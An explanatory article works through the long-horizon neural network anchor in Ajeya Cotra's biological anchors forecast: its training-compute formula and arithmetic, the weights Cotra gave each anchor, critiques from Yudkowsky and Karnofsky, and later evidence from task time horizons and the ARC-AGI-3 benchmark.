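# The long-horizon neural network anchor in Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors forecast

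## What the long-horizon anchor is and how its figure is calculated

The long-horizon neural network anchor is an estimate of how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that speeds up world economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%. Its median is about 1e38 FLOP (arithmetic operations), where 1e38 means a 1 followed by 38 zeros. The most computation-heavy training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, used about 1e23 FLOP, so the anchor's median is about 1e15 times larger.

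The estimate comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on reducing risks from AI. Cotra asked when an AI developer would be able to afford the computation to train a "transformative model", a single model which, copied and put to work everywhere, would bring about the tenfold acceleration. She first estimated how much computation the training would take with the algorithms and architectures of 2020, and then when somebody could pay for that much, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. The anchors are used only for the first estimate. When she shared the draft, in a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the particular numbers were "very much in flux".

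In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra recalled an older forecasting tradition, that of Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, who estimated the brain's computing power and then asked when a computer that powerful would be cheap. She thought this left out most of the cost, which is in finding a program that makes the computer behave like a mind. Training is the search for that program, and her report tried to estimate how much that search would cost.

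Nobody knows what should count as the computation that "trained" the human brain, so Cotra made six estimates. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32, about 1e24 FLOP, which her adjustments raise to a median of about 1e28. The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by every nervous system since the first neurons, about 1e41 FLOP. For the genome anchor, about 3e33 FLOP, she assumes a model that runs on brain-like amounts of computation but has only as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the human genome has bytes. For the other three, the neural network anchors, she assumes a model somewhat larger than the brain and built like the networks of 2020. These three differ only in how much experience goes into each training sample, which is seconds or minutes for the short-horizon anchor, hours or days for the medium, and months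 or years for the long.

### Samples and horizons

Cotra measures a model's experience in subjective seconds, a unit that does not depend on how fast the hardware runs. One subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second. In its 2022 visual guide to the report, the research group Epoch AI repeats her example of reading. People read three or four words a second, so a language model goes through one subjective second for every three or four words it processes. If it reads 3,000 words in one second of clock time, it has gone through roughly a thousand subjective seconds.

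Training makes small changes to a model's parameters and keeps the ones that help. The effective horizon length is the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, that the model must process before anyone can tell whether a change helped or hurt. That much experience counts as one sample.

A model that predicts the next word of a text has a very short horizon, because each guess can be checked against the real word immediately. Running a company has a much longer one. A founder who picks a product or hires a head of sales may wait a year or more to learn whether the choice was right, and by then many other choices have also affected the result. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a blog post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, draws much the same contrast and adds that a model in a data centre can practise next-word prediction a billion times a day but cannot practise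 founding companies that way.

Cotra gave Filan several examples of increasing length between these extremes. A sample might be a ten-minute game of StarCraft that ends in a win or a loss, or an hour spent on a hard mathematics problem before checking the answer in the back of the book. It might also be an animal's life up to the point where it has or has not reproduced, which is the sense in which evolution had a horizon of years.

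Under the report's definition, which the AI Futures Project quotes at length, several things besides delay can lengthen a horizon: sparse or noisy feedback, consequences that depend on luck, and rare inputs that matter a great deal. In the interview, though, Cotra treated noise somewhat differently. An image classifier that learns only half the time whether its label was right needs more images, but it can process them all in parallel. Suppose instead that a robot must walk to the kitchen, put on a pot of coffee, wait for it to boil and pour a cup before anyone grades it. Even if the grade is perfectly clear, the robot has to do those steps one after another to earn it. Cotra was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as current ones, but not that horizons would stay the same, because they had already been growing. She said the Atari-playing systems of 2015 took into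 account only about the next seven seconds, while the StarCraft and Dota systems of 2020 took into account the next five to ten minutes.

A subjective year can pass in much less than a calendar year. Cotra expected that a model in a long-horizon training run would have to take thousands of steps per second, because training at human speed would take too long. She imagined a few subjective years passing in a few hours. A long horizon requires more computation because the model has to run through the whole horizon to produce one sample.

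### The formula and its inputs

For all three neural network anchors, Cotra estimates the cost of training with one product:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds per sample, and K × P^α is the number of samples, where P is the number of parameters and K and α are constants. Multiplying F (operations per second) by H (seconds per sample) and the number of samples gives a total in operations.

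F is about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. It starts from an estimate of the human brain's computation, which Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had studied in a separate report. The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, each firing around once a second. The central estimate assumes one to ten operations per firing, which gives about 1e15 FLOP per second. Neurons could also do complicated processing internally, but there are roughly a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so each would have to do a great deal of it to change the total. Cotra then raised the estimate by a factor of ten, an adjustment she presented as a judgement. She told Filan that a transformative model need not do everything a brain does, which might lower the figure by a factor of ten, but that the things people design tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than what evolution produced. Her examples were cameras,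 which fall short of eyes, and solar panels, which convert sunlight better than leaves but cost far more to make.

Cotra derived P, about 3e14 parameters, from F. In typical networks, each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 operations per output. She estimated that a model working at human speed would need to produce 0.1 to 10 outputs a second. She checked this range against several human rates: synapses fire 0.1 to 2 times a second, people speak about 2.5 words a second, and fighter pilots' reaction times approach a tenth of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second, so a model with an F of 1e16 could have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Cotra thought researchers would try to keep the number down, because models with fewer parameters need less data, and for simplicity she set P about 30 times lower than F. This puts P slightly below the number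 of synapses in the brain.

The exponent α, about 0.8, describes how the need for data grows with the size of the model. At 0.8, a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the samples. Theoretical results mostly point to an exponent of 1, meaning data in strict proportion to parameters. The measurements on real networks that Cotra considered ran from 0.37 to 1.39, and she settled on 0.8 with a wide margin either side. (Later evidence bears on this choice, and on the formula more generally.)

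K sets the overall level, and its value is harder to determine. In Part 3 of the draft, where Cotra sets out the anchors, the figure of 1,700 appears only in a side calculation for a much smaller model that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person. She assumes a horizon of one hour, 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and at least 3e9 parameters, and gets 2e25 FLOP, or about $200 million at 2020 prices. The printed formula mistakenly raises 1e11 to the power 0.8, which would give about 4e26 FLOP. Raising the 3e9 parameters to that power instead, with K = 1,700, reproduces her result.

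Cotra called the remaining variable, H, her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought any value from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible. For the long-horizon anchor, the central value is about one subjective year, or 3.2e7 seconds. She based this on the generation times over which evolution shaped animals' ability to learn.

F affects the total both directly and through P, which rises and falls with F. A brain estimate ten times higher therefore means ten times the computation per second and about six times as many samples. Cotra rounds the combined effect to two orders of magnitude.

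### Working the product

With the central values, the calculation for the long-horizon anchor runs as follows.

1. P^α is 3e14 to the power 0.8, or about 3.8e11.
2. Multiplying by K = 1,700 gives about 6.5e14 samples, roughly two for every parameter.
3. Each sample lasts 3.2e7 subjective seconds, so the model must process about 2e22 subjective seconds of experience.
4. At 1e16 FLOP for each of those seconds, training takes about 2e38 FLOP.

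Cotra's published median is about 1e38, which is within a factor of two of the simple product. The experience in step 3 comes to about 650 trillion years. By comparison, Cotra estimates that the language model GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading, and AlphaStar on 400,000 years of StarCraft.

The short- and medium-horizon anchors differ from the long-horizon anchor only in H. Cotra gave each anchor a range of horizons spanning a factor of 1,000 and treated every factor of ten within it as equally likely, so the median is the geometric mean of the range's endpoints.

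| Anchor | Range of H, in subjective seconds | The same range in familiar units | Median H | Product with K = 1,700 | Cotra's published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 to 1,000 | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2e32 FLOP | 1e31 FLOP |
| Medium horizon | 1,000 to 1e6 | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 2e35 FLOP | 3e34 FLOP |
| Long horizon | 1e6 to 1e9 | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2e38 FLOP | 1e38 FLOP |

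The bottom of the short range is close to the horizons of the shortest-horizon problems that machine learning already handled in 2020. The top of the long range is longer than an ancestral human needed to grow up and have children. In the draft, the long range starts at 8.8 hours instead of 12 days. This must be a mistake, since 8.8 hours is the median of the medium range. If the long range started there, it would span a factor of over 30,000, and its median would be about two months instead of the one year Cotra gives.

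The last two columns of the table do not agree. The product is too high by a factor of about 20 for the short horizon, 7 for the medium and 2 for the long. Cotra does not explain these differences in Part 3.

Some of the gap probably comes from K. She got her medians from a simulation that draws each input from a wide distribution, and 1,700 may not be the centre of the distribution she used for K. The genome anchor also suggests this, because the same product, with that anchor's parameter count and horizon, gives nearly 4e34 FLOP, while her published figure is 3e33. A K of around 260 would bring the three neural network anchors to 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37. The distributions may also be lopsided, in which case the median of the product need not equal the product of the medians.

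Neither explanation accounts for the unevenness. If only H differs between the anchors, and its range rises by a factor of exactly 1,000 each time, then the medians must also rise by a factor of exactly 1,000, whatever the other inputs are. Cotra's published medians differ by factors of about 3,000. Rounding may be the cause. Epoch AI lists the three medians as 1e32, 3e34 and 1e37, which differ by factors of only about 300, and true values near 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37 would be within a factor of about three of every number on both lists. This is a guess, and if it is right, the long-horizon median is closer to 3e37 than to 1e38. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the overall estimate. Cotra told Filan that her answer for the computation needed to train a transformative model spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

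## The case for long horizons, and the weight Cotra gave it

The argument for setting H at about a year starts from what a transformative model would have to do. Cotra saw two ways that a single model trained in 2020 could have sped up growth enough to double the world economy by about 2024. It could take over a wide range of jobs more or less at once, or it could do the hardest parts of science and engineering and so bring forward another growth-raising technology, such as whole brain emulation. A model that can substitute for any worker has to pick up new skills on the job as fast as a person does. An automated scientist has to navigate a research field with very little help, because human researchers couldn't keep up. Either way, the model must learn things that its training data did not fully cover, about as efficiently as people do.

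Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, is far less efficient than human learning. A professional StarCraft player trains for a few years, while AlphaStar needed 400,000 years' worth of training and OpenAI's Dota-playing system needed 7,000. Cotra judged that GPT-3, even after 3,000 years' worth of reading, was much less useful than a person in virtually every language-based job. She suspected that people learn faster because they can reason about what a piece of information implies and change their minds accordingly, while gradient descent applies one rule to every data point. Researchers had used gradient descent for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so she doubted that anyone would soon write a learning rule by hand that was as good as the human one.

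That leaves meta-learning, which means using a crude rule such as gradient descent to find a model that has its own, better way of learning. The crude rule is still wasteful, but developers need to use it only once to get a model that learns quickly.

Cotra guessed that natural selection had done much the same thing. Bees, octopuses and crows can learn tricks that their ancestors never needed, and dogs can learn over a few months to herd sheep or guide the blind. She took this as a sign that selection had been improving the ability to learn for hundreds of millions of generations, by shaping the brain's layout, attention, motivation and childhood development. Those generations lasted several months or years on average. If the difference between a good learner and a slightly worse one took about a lifetime to affect selection, a training run might need that long to detect it too. Any other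 mental ability that evolved this way could have an equally long horizon, though Cotra thought meta-learning was the most likely case.

The last step is the weakest. The length of a generation shows how often evolution got feedback, but seeing how well an animal learns may take much less time. An afternoon can be enough with a crow, for example. Cotra herself offered generation times only as a starting assumption and said that the true horizon could be much shorter.

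The long-horizon anchor does not require every training sample to be long. If a tenth of the samples last a year and the rest are very short, the average is still over a month, which is within the anchor's range. If only one in a hundred lasts a year, the average falls to under four days, and the medium-horizon anchor fits better. When Cotra began her investigation, she found it most intuitive that a few very long samples would account for most of the training compute, but by the end she was very uncertain.

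### The training run Cotra pictured

Her most vivid example resembles sped-up evolution. Several copies of a model compete and cooperate for reward in a rich simulated world, over episodes that last several subjective years. After each episode, reinforcement learning or an evolutionary algorithm adjusts the model toward whatever earned more reward.

The copies need others to interact with because, on one account of human evolution, people became intelligent largely by dealing with other people. Someone slightly cleverer than the neighbours could win more allies and outwit more enemies, so later generations had to be cleverer still. OpenAI had already tried something similar on a very small scale in its hide-and-seek experiment, where two teams of simulated agents developed strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had taught them.

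Cotra did not think the simulated society was essential. A model could also do ordinary work and get feedback late, for example by spending a few subjective years on a theorem or a novel before a person judged the result. People could take part in only a tiny fraction of the training, since the model would get through those years in a few hours. The central estimate requires about 650 trillion samples, so if each took four hours and the whole run took a year, roughly 300 billion copies of the model would have to run at the same time.

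### Why nobody had done it on a small scale

If meta-learning is the way to transformative AI, one might expect impressive small-scale examples of it by 2020, but Cotra knew of none. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, but mostly tasks that a person could do in under a minute from the description alone. Her explanation was that the models were too small and the horizons too short. She checked whether this was plausible with the side calculation about learning a new video game, which is where the K of 1,700 comes from.

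1. A person needs a few hours to get good at a new game, so she set the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds.
2. She guessed that the model would have to be bigger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's. A mouse has about 1e12 synapses, which implies about 1e12 FLOP per second. She took a tenth of that, 1e11, and gave the model 3e9 parameters.
3. The number of samples is 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8, or about 6.5e10. That is 65 billion one-hour sessions, over seven million years of play.
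4. Multiplying 3,600 by 1e11 and by 6.5e10 gives about 2e25 FLOP.

At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, which Cotra called optimistic for 2020, the run would cost about $200 million, compared with around $1 million for AlphaStar. She was not surprised that nobody had done it, since nobody was likely to spend 200 times as much on a model whose main ability was learning video games.

This removes an objection to the long-horizon anchor but is not evidence for it, because the results seen by 2020 would have been the same whether meta-learning needs long samples or doesn't work.

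### Two other anchors with the same premise

Cotra also assumed for the genome and evolution anchors that developers must train the model to have some ability that evolution selected for. The three estimates differ in how much she assumed human design would help.

For the genome anchor, Cotra made the samples even longer, between 1 and 32 subjective years. This anchor still needs less training compute because it ties the number of parameters to the genome's 7.5e8 bytes. That is 400,000 times fewer parameters than in the long-horizon anchor, so the model needs far fewer samples. The intuition is that evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains, rather than through all possible large brains, and human designers might do something similar.

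Cotra was quite sceptical that researchers could soon find designs in which each parameter takes part in millions of operations per step, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks. If such designs were easy to find, she reasoned, researchers would already have been using them to save money. She found it more plausible to train an ordinary network and treat the genome as a clue to how much of the training has to be long-horizon.

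She also thought that the video-game example counted against the genome anchor under either reading. Mice have about as much DNA as people, so the model would again have 7.5e8 parameters. With one sample per parameter, she put the cost at $2.25 million (her own inputs give $2.7 million), and she thought somebody should have succeeded already at that price. But her $200 million estimate allows about 22 samples per parameter, so the two costs are not comparable. If both estimates use the same formula, the genome version costs nearly $80 million, and it is hardly more surprising that nobody had spent that much than that nobody had spent $200 million. The lack of a video-game learner is therefore much weaker evidence against the genome anchor than Cotra took it to be.

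For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that human design saves almost no computation compared with simulating natural selection from a primitive nerve net. She estimated that nervous systems have existed for about 1e16 seconds. She also assumed that about 1e21 animals were alive at any moment, and that the typical one was something like a nematode worm, with a nervous system performing 10,000 FLOP per second. Multiplying these three numbers gives 1e41 FLOP, a thousand times the long-horizon median.

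Cotra thought a search could be more efficient than evolution, because animal populations were probably far larger than necessary and luck had a lot to do with which animals survived. She still didn't lower the evolution anchor, partly because she might have undercounted evolution's computation elsewhere. A large cut would also have put it below the long-horizon anchor, which seemed odd because the evolution hypothesis assumes less efficient training. The gap between the two anchors is therefore partly her choice, and the evolution anchor does little to confirm the long-horizon figure independently.

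### How the anchor got its 15%

Cotra called the long-horizon anchor a "naive default" view that "errs conservative", meaning it is more likely to overestimate than underestimate the compute needed for training. She considered its inputs either fairly standard or somewhat cautious, and it doesn't account for shortcuts such as human feedback or splitting long tasks into short ones.

Training would require more compute than the long-horizon estimate only if gradient descent could not find a transformative model at that scale, or if some of the numbers behind the estimate were far too low, for instance because the model had to be many orders of magnitude larger than the brain. Cotra saw no strong reason to expect either. Her framework implied that the AI of 2020 should be much less capable than a mouse and somewhat more capable than a bee, which did not seem obviously wrong to her. She gave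 about an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor, or one with a lower compute estimate, would suffice. She could understand a probability of one in three, but not one much lower.

She then divided the 80% among five anchors. The lifetime anchor got only 5%, because AI systems needed far more examples than people do, and because companies could already have afforded much of what it predicts. The short-horizon anchor got 20%, since several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training computation. The genome anchor got 10%. The medium-horizon anchor got the most, 30%. She reasoned that if meta-learning naturally has a horizon of months, shortcuts might well cut it by a factor of 100 or 1,000, and less probably by a factor of 100,000 or more. The remaining 15% went to the long-horizon anchor.

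| Anchor | Median training cost | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 FLOP | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1e31 FLOP | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3e33 FLOP | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 FLOP | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 1e38 FLOP | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 1e41 FLOP | 10% | 90% |
| None of these | higher still | 10% | 100% |

Some summaries of the report swap the weights of the short and long anchors. The table follows Part 3 of the draft and gives Cotra's best guess. She also made a conservative and an aggressive version of the whole forecast. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (Grilo and Holm, 2022) reports that their median dates for transformative AI were about 2090 and 2040, compared with 2050 for the best guess.

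The 15% is Cotra's probability that the smallest training run that works would need about as much compute as the long-horizon anchor predicts. She put the probability that a long-horizon training run would work much higher, at about 80%. The 15% is what was left after her other guesses, so it depends entirely on them. Someone who agreed with her about the 80% but gave the medium-horizon anchor 40% would have only 5% left for the long-horizon one, without having learned anything new about long horizons.

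David Roodman, who reviewed the report in 2022, disliked averaging separate anchors and wanted a method that would reconcile them. Commenters on *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses, so it is right to give each a probability. Cotra also describes them this way, and the commenters seem to be correct on this point.

Cotra's model is very sensitive to the distribution of training requirements, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023), which compares her inputs with those of a forecasting tournament. But the weight on the long-horizon anchor matters less than one might expect, because anchors with lower compute requirements offset it. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would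 barely change the forecast. Dropping only the long-horizon anchor would move the forecast earlier, and relying on that anchor alone would move it much later.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in late 2021, regardless of how Cotra weighted the anchors. He observed that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He thought computation was no better a guide, because evolution and human programmers use it so differently that the amount one needed doesn't help estimate the amount the other will need. He expected the first human-level AI to come from methods nobody yet knew, in which case the parameters and samples Cotra estimated might not even exist in the successful design.

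Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, agreed with part of this. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he called it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI by blind trial and error on long-horizon tasks. He still valued the long-horizon and evolution anchors because they give a rough latest date. If a very wasteful method would work, then by the time somebody can afford it, somebody will probably have succeeded, by that method or a cheaper one. Karnofsky also thought that if long-horizon tasks did turn out to be important, it was hard to imagine enough computation for them by 2036, so the long-horizon anchor also limits how early a date one can be confident of. He answered Yudkowsky's point about evolution by arguing that people can surely use computation at least as intelligently as natural selection did, which makes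 evolution's total relevant as an upper limit even if it is a poor central estimate.

Such a ceiling holds only if the wasteful method would work at all, and Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed about that. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT-style network, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with the techniques of the time, would stall not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to such a network, with decades of further improvements, would probably succeed. Cotra's 80% is her estimate on the same question.

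Events so far fit Karnofsky's view better on this point. As Alexander notes, by early 2026 no new paradigm had replaced deep learning, and larger training runs had kept producing better models fairly predictably. Yudkowsky did better on timing. He had argued for dates well before 2050 because either deep learning would pay off quickly or researchers would find something better in the meantime, and Alexander judges that deep learning did pay off quickly.

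## The case that shorter horizons are enough

If deep learning did produce valuable results quickly, one likely reason is that developers found ways to teach long tasks with short training samples. Cotra listed several such ways in 2020, alongside her case for long horizons. She already thought networks trained on short-horizon problems could take over or greatly speed up more than 5% of the valuable work people did, including customer service calls and routine coding. Her list was mainly about harder work, whose results take months or years to appear.

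### Teaching long tasks with short samples

People who know what tends to work can grade an action long before its results come in, as adults do when they praise a child for brushing her teeth. A developer can likewise ask people to rate a model's behaviour during a task, or train the model to imitate experts. If judging an action takes a much smaller network than performing it, the developer can train a small grader on a modest number of human ratings and use it to grade the large model many times.

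A long decision may also consist of short steps. In Cotra's example, a founder sells a company because the offer is good. The founder thinks the offer is good because the company isn't worth more, and thinks it isn't worth more because the user base is unlikely to grow. A developer could train a model on single steps like these, have it chain many of them into a decision, and then train it to reach the same decision directly. DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero learned similarly. It used a slow search to find better moves than its network's first guess, then trained the network toward those moves.

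Some skills may carry over from short tasks to long ones. For example, the easiest way to do well on addition problems of many sizes is probably to learn the rules of addition, which work for numbers of any length. Cotra expected some carryover in general, since people can plan for outcomes more than a generation away even though natural selection worked one generation at a time.

Other long-horizon skills may need very few examples. Suppose a simulated body earns a reward only for moving left for 10,000 steps. It has to learn to control its limbs, which is complicated but gets quick feedback. It also has to learn to go left, and although each attempt takes 10,000 steps, a few attempts may be enough to learn one simple fact. OpenAI's Dota system beat people at a game lasting about 20 minutes, although its training had a horizon of only about two minutes. Cotra thought this might be because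 its fast combat was so good that it could win with mediocre strategy.

Cotra also pointed out that some valuable work comes in short episodes. A venture capitalist, for example, studies one company after another and decides whether to invest in each. In other cases, the model might have to act only at the start, and a simulation that takes little compute could calculate what happened afterwards.

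Cotra expected all this to take years of engineering, so she thought it was more likely to bring horizons down to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. But her forecast gave each horizon the same probability in every future year, which probably made her dates somewhat too late.

### How much a few long samples cost

Most of these methods would reduce the number of long samples but not eliminate them. Because H is an average, a few very long samples can still dominate it. If one sample in a hundred lasts a year, H is still about 3.7 days, and training takes a hundredth of the compute it would take if every sample lasted a year.

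An average horizon of 32 seconds, the median of the short-horizon anchor, allows only one sample in a million to last a year. The central estimate calls for about 650 trillion samples, so 650 million of them could still be a year long. Someone who favours the short-horizon anchor therefore doesn't have to believe that a model can learn to run a company from a handful of attempts.

Cotra also tried a smoother mix, with timescales running from one second to a billion seconds (32 years), each ten times longer than the one before. A fraction q of the samples has the shortest timescale, the same fraction of the remainder has the next shortest, and so on, until all the samples left have the longest. She gave the averages for q = 0.2 and q = 0.8, and the other two rows below are calculated the same way.

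| q | Average horizon | Share of samples lasting 32 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.4 years | 13% |
| 0.5 | 25 days | 1 in 500 |
| 0.8 | 15 minutes | 1 in 2 million |
| 0.9 | 9 seconds | 1 in a billion |

The average is so sensitive to q because each step up makes the samples ten times longer but multiplies their number by 1 − q. If q is below 0.9, the longer samples take more compute in total than the shorter ones. Even at 0.8, over half the average comes from the one sample in two million that lasts 32 years. Moving q from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts training compute by a factor of about 150,000, and in 2020 nobody had a good way to estimate q for a transformative model. Cotra found that differing intuitions about how horizons mix were an important source of disagreement among the people she consulted.

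The main reason to expect a high q is that predicting text may teach a model most of what it needs, because predicting words well requires learning concepts that are useful elsewhere. A developer could then finish with a small amount of training on the long task itself. H describes the whole training run, so it could stay near one second even if the model later did work that takes a year.

But if H is always near one second, the formula gives the same training compute for a model that summarises articles as for an equally large one that runs a company. H was the only input that could reflect how much harder it is to learn to run a company. Anyone who sets H near one second for both tasks needs a separate reason to think that training on prediction, plus a little extra training, will be enough for a model to run a company.

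### Cotra's change of mind in 2022

In 2022, Cotra gave short horizons more weight than she had in her 2020 draft, largely because she had lowered her bar for the first transformative model. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because faster AI research would soon produce the more general model. For example, if people would need ten years to build an automated scientist, automated AI researchers that made the field move ten times as fast would shorten the wait to one year.

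AI research also seemed to suit short-horizon training. Developers can collect enormous amounts of code, and code contains most of the reasoning that went into it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting behind it. A model that learned slowly and stayed close to its training data might therefore still speed up AI research a great deal. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments, and automating their work wouldn't supply more chips to run them on.

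Cotra now also gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly brain size, with a horizon of about one second, would be enough. With K = 1,700 and the other central values, training such a model would take about 6.5e30 FLOP, about one-thirtieth of what the same calculation gives for the short-horizon anchor. These changes and several other revisions moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040.

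Cotra did not concede that anyone had found a way to do meta-learning with little compute. She still thought language models picked up only tasks that a person would grasp immediately, such as translating a sentence after seeing two examples. EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from about two hours of play each, did not persuade her either. She thought it spent those hours learning facts that a person would work out in about a minute, such as which way the paddle moves and that touching an enemy is fatal. She said it would count as meta-learning if a model trained on a number of different video games and then learned to play a new one decently in a few hours.

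### Long tasks in 2025 and 2026

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compares models by their task time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. At the start of 2026 the longest was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra, who had joined METR, predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and she wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that her forecast already looked much too conservative. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

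The 12-hour estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. It had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Horizons also depend heavily on the type of work. In 2025, METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks.

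The 12 hours is a task time horizon, which measures what a finished model can do by how many working hours the same task would take a person. The model itself is usually much faster. H instead describes the samples a model trains on, so a model trained only on one-second samples could in principle have a task time horizon of a week. Such a model would be excellent evidence that short samples are enough, but outsiders mostly couldn't recognise it because they don't know how long the training samples were.

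The AI Futures Project guessed in 2025 that training was perhaps 90% next-word prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. Even if samples in that last 1% took an hour each, they would add only 36 seconds to the average. If the guess was roughly right, models were learning to do tasks that take several hours from training with an average horizon of about a minute. Developers may well have lengthened their training tasks since then.

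Part of the explanation seems to be that long tasks can be built from short ones. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes two software projects, each big enough to take a person years, on which AI agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work mostly by themselves. The agents could write tests, run them, fix whatever failed and repeat, which in effect split one very long task into thousands of short ones, so an early mistake rarely ruined the project. The code was poor, but the post puts the agents' 50% time horizon somewhere between a month and several years for easily checked software that needs few new ideas.

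Cotra suspects that most long projects can be broken into shorter tasks. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, since each step depends on the last, but teams routinely split up a month's work and nearly always split up a year's. In Planned Obsolescence she suggested that an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing and others carrying out the pieces. She doubted that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. She also allowed that a mathematician who spends a year on one conjecture may be doing a single year-long task.

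Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, tested whether short problems can teach a model to handle longer ones. They linked school maths problems into chains, so that the answer to one became a number in the next, and rewarded a small language model only for getting the final answer right. Training began with single problems and worked up to chains of five. Accuracy on five-problem chains rose from 3.6% to 9.8%, and on pairs from 35% to 59%. The model's score on a difficult competition test, which the training didn't include, rose from 5% to 10.5%.

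The same amount of training on single problems barely helped with the chains, leaving accuracy on chains of five at 3.9%. Training only on chains of five was worse (1.5%), because the model solved so few at first that it had almost no successes to learn from. Practice on long chains was therefore necessary, and lengthening them gradually made it practical. The model also had to learn more than how to avoid slips on individual problems. The original model solved 83% of single problems, so if its errors were independent it should have solved about 69% of pairs, but it solved only half that many.

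Motwani and colleagues could also use more short chains and fewer long ones without losing accuracy, but training then took more computation overall. By Cotra's arithmetic, using fewer long samples should have reduced the computation needed. These tasks take minutes, however, and the result may not hold for tasks that take months.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes close to the test Cotra proposed in 2022. An AI gets unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as testing novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. The score depends on both whether the AI finishes and how few actions it uses, so it can't score well by trying everything.

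When the benchmark launched in 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. Claude Opus 5 later raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2% (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). By November, ARC Prize's *Results* (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

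Astra also learned about as quickly as a person, at least when measured by the number of actions it took. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that once a leading model has grasped how a game works, it generally plays within the human range of efficiency, although the benchmark's designers had expected that even a successful AI might need to explore much more than people do.

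Cotra's test would allow these results even if developers had trained their models on similar games, since her hypothetical model trains on many games before it meets the new one. By late 2026, models had passed something very like her test, at least for simple games, so the doubts she still had in 2022 about efficient learning look much weaker.

Some smaller models still scored under 6% that autumn, including two that got about 95% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles. This fits Cotra's view that earlier models were too small, and their horizons too short, for impressive meta-learning. The scores alone can't separate those two causes.

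### What defenders of long horizons can still answer

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately simple, and a person can learn one much faster than a profession or a new branch of mathematics. The long-horizon argument was always mainly about skills that take months to acquire. Astra's score also depended heavily on preserving its reasoning between steps. A model that learns this way keeps what it has learned in working memory, without changing its parameters. Working memory is enough for a game, but months on the job would produce far more to remember.

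Cotra's formula is also consistent with the game results, since developers have now used more than the 2e25 FLOP she estimated for a model that learns new games. A defender can argue that such models appeared roughly when the formula allowed, and that learning efficiently over months still requires training samples that last months.

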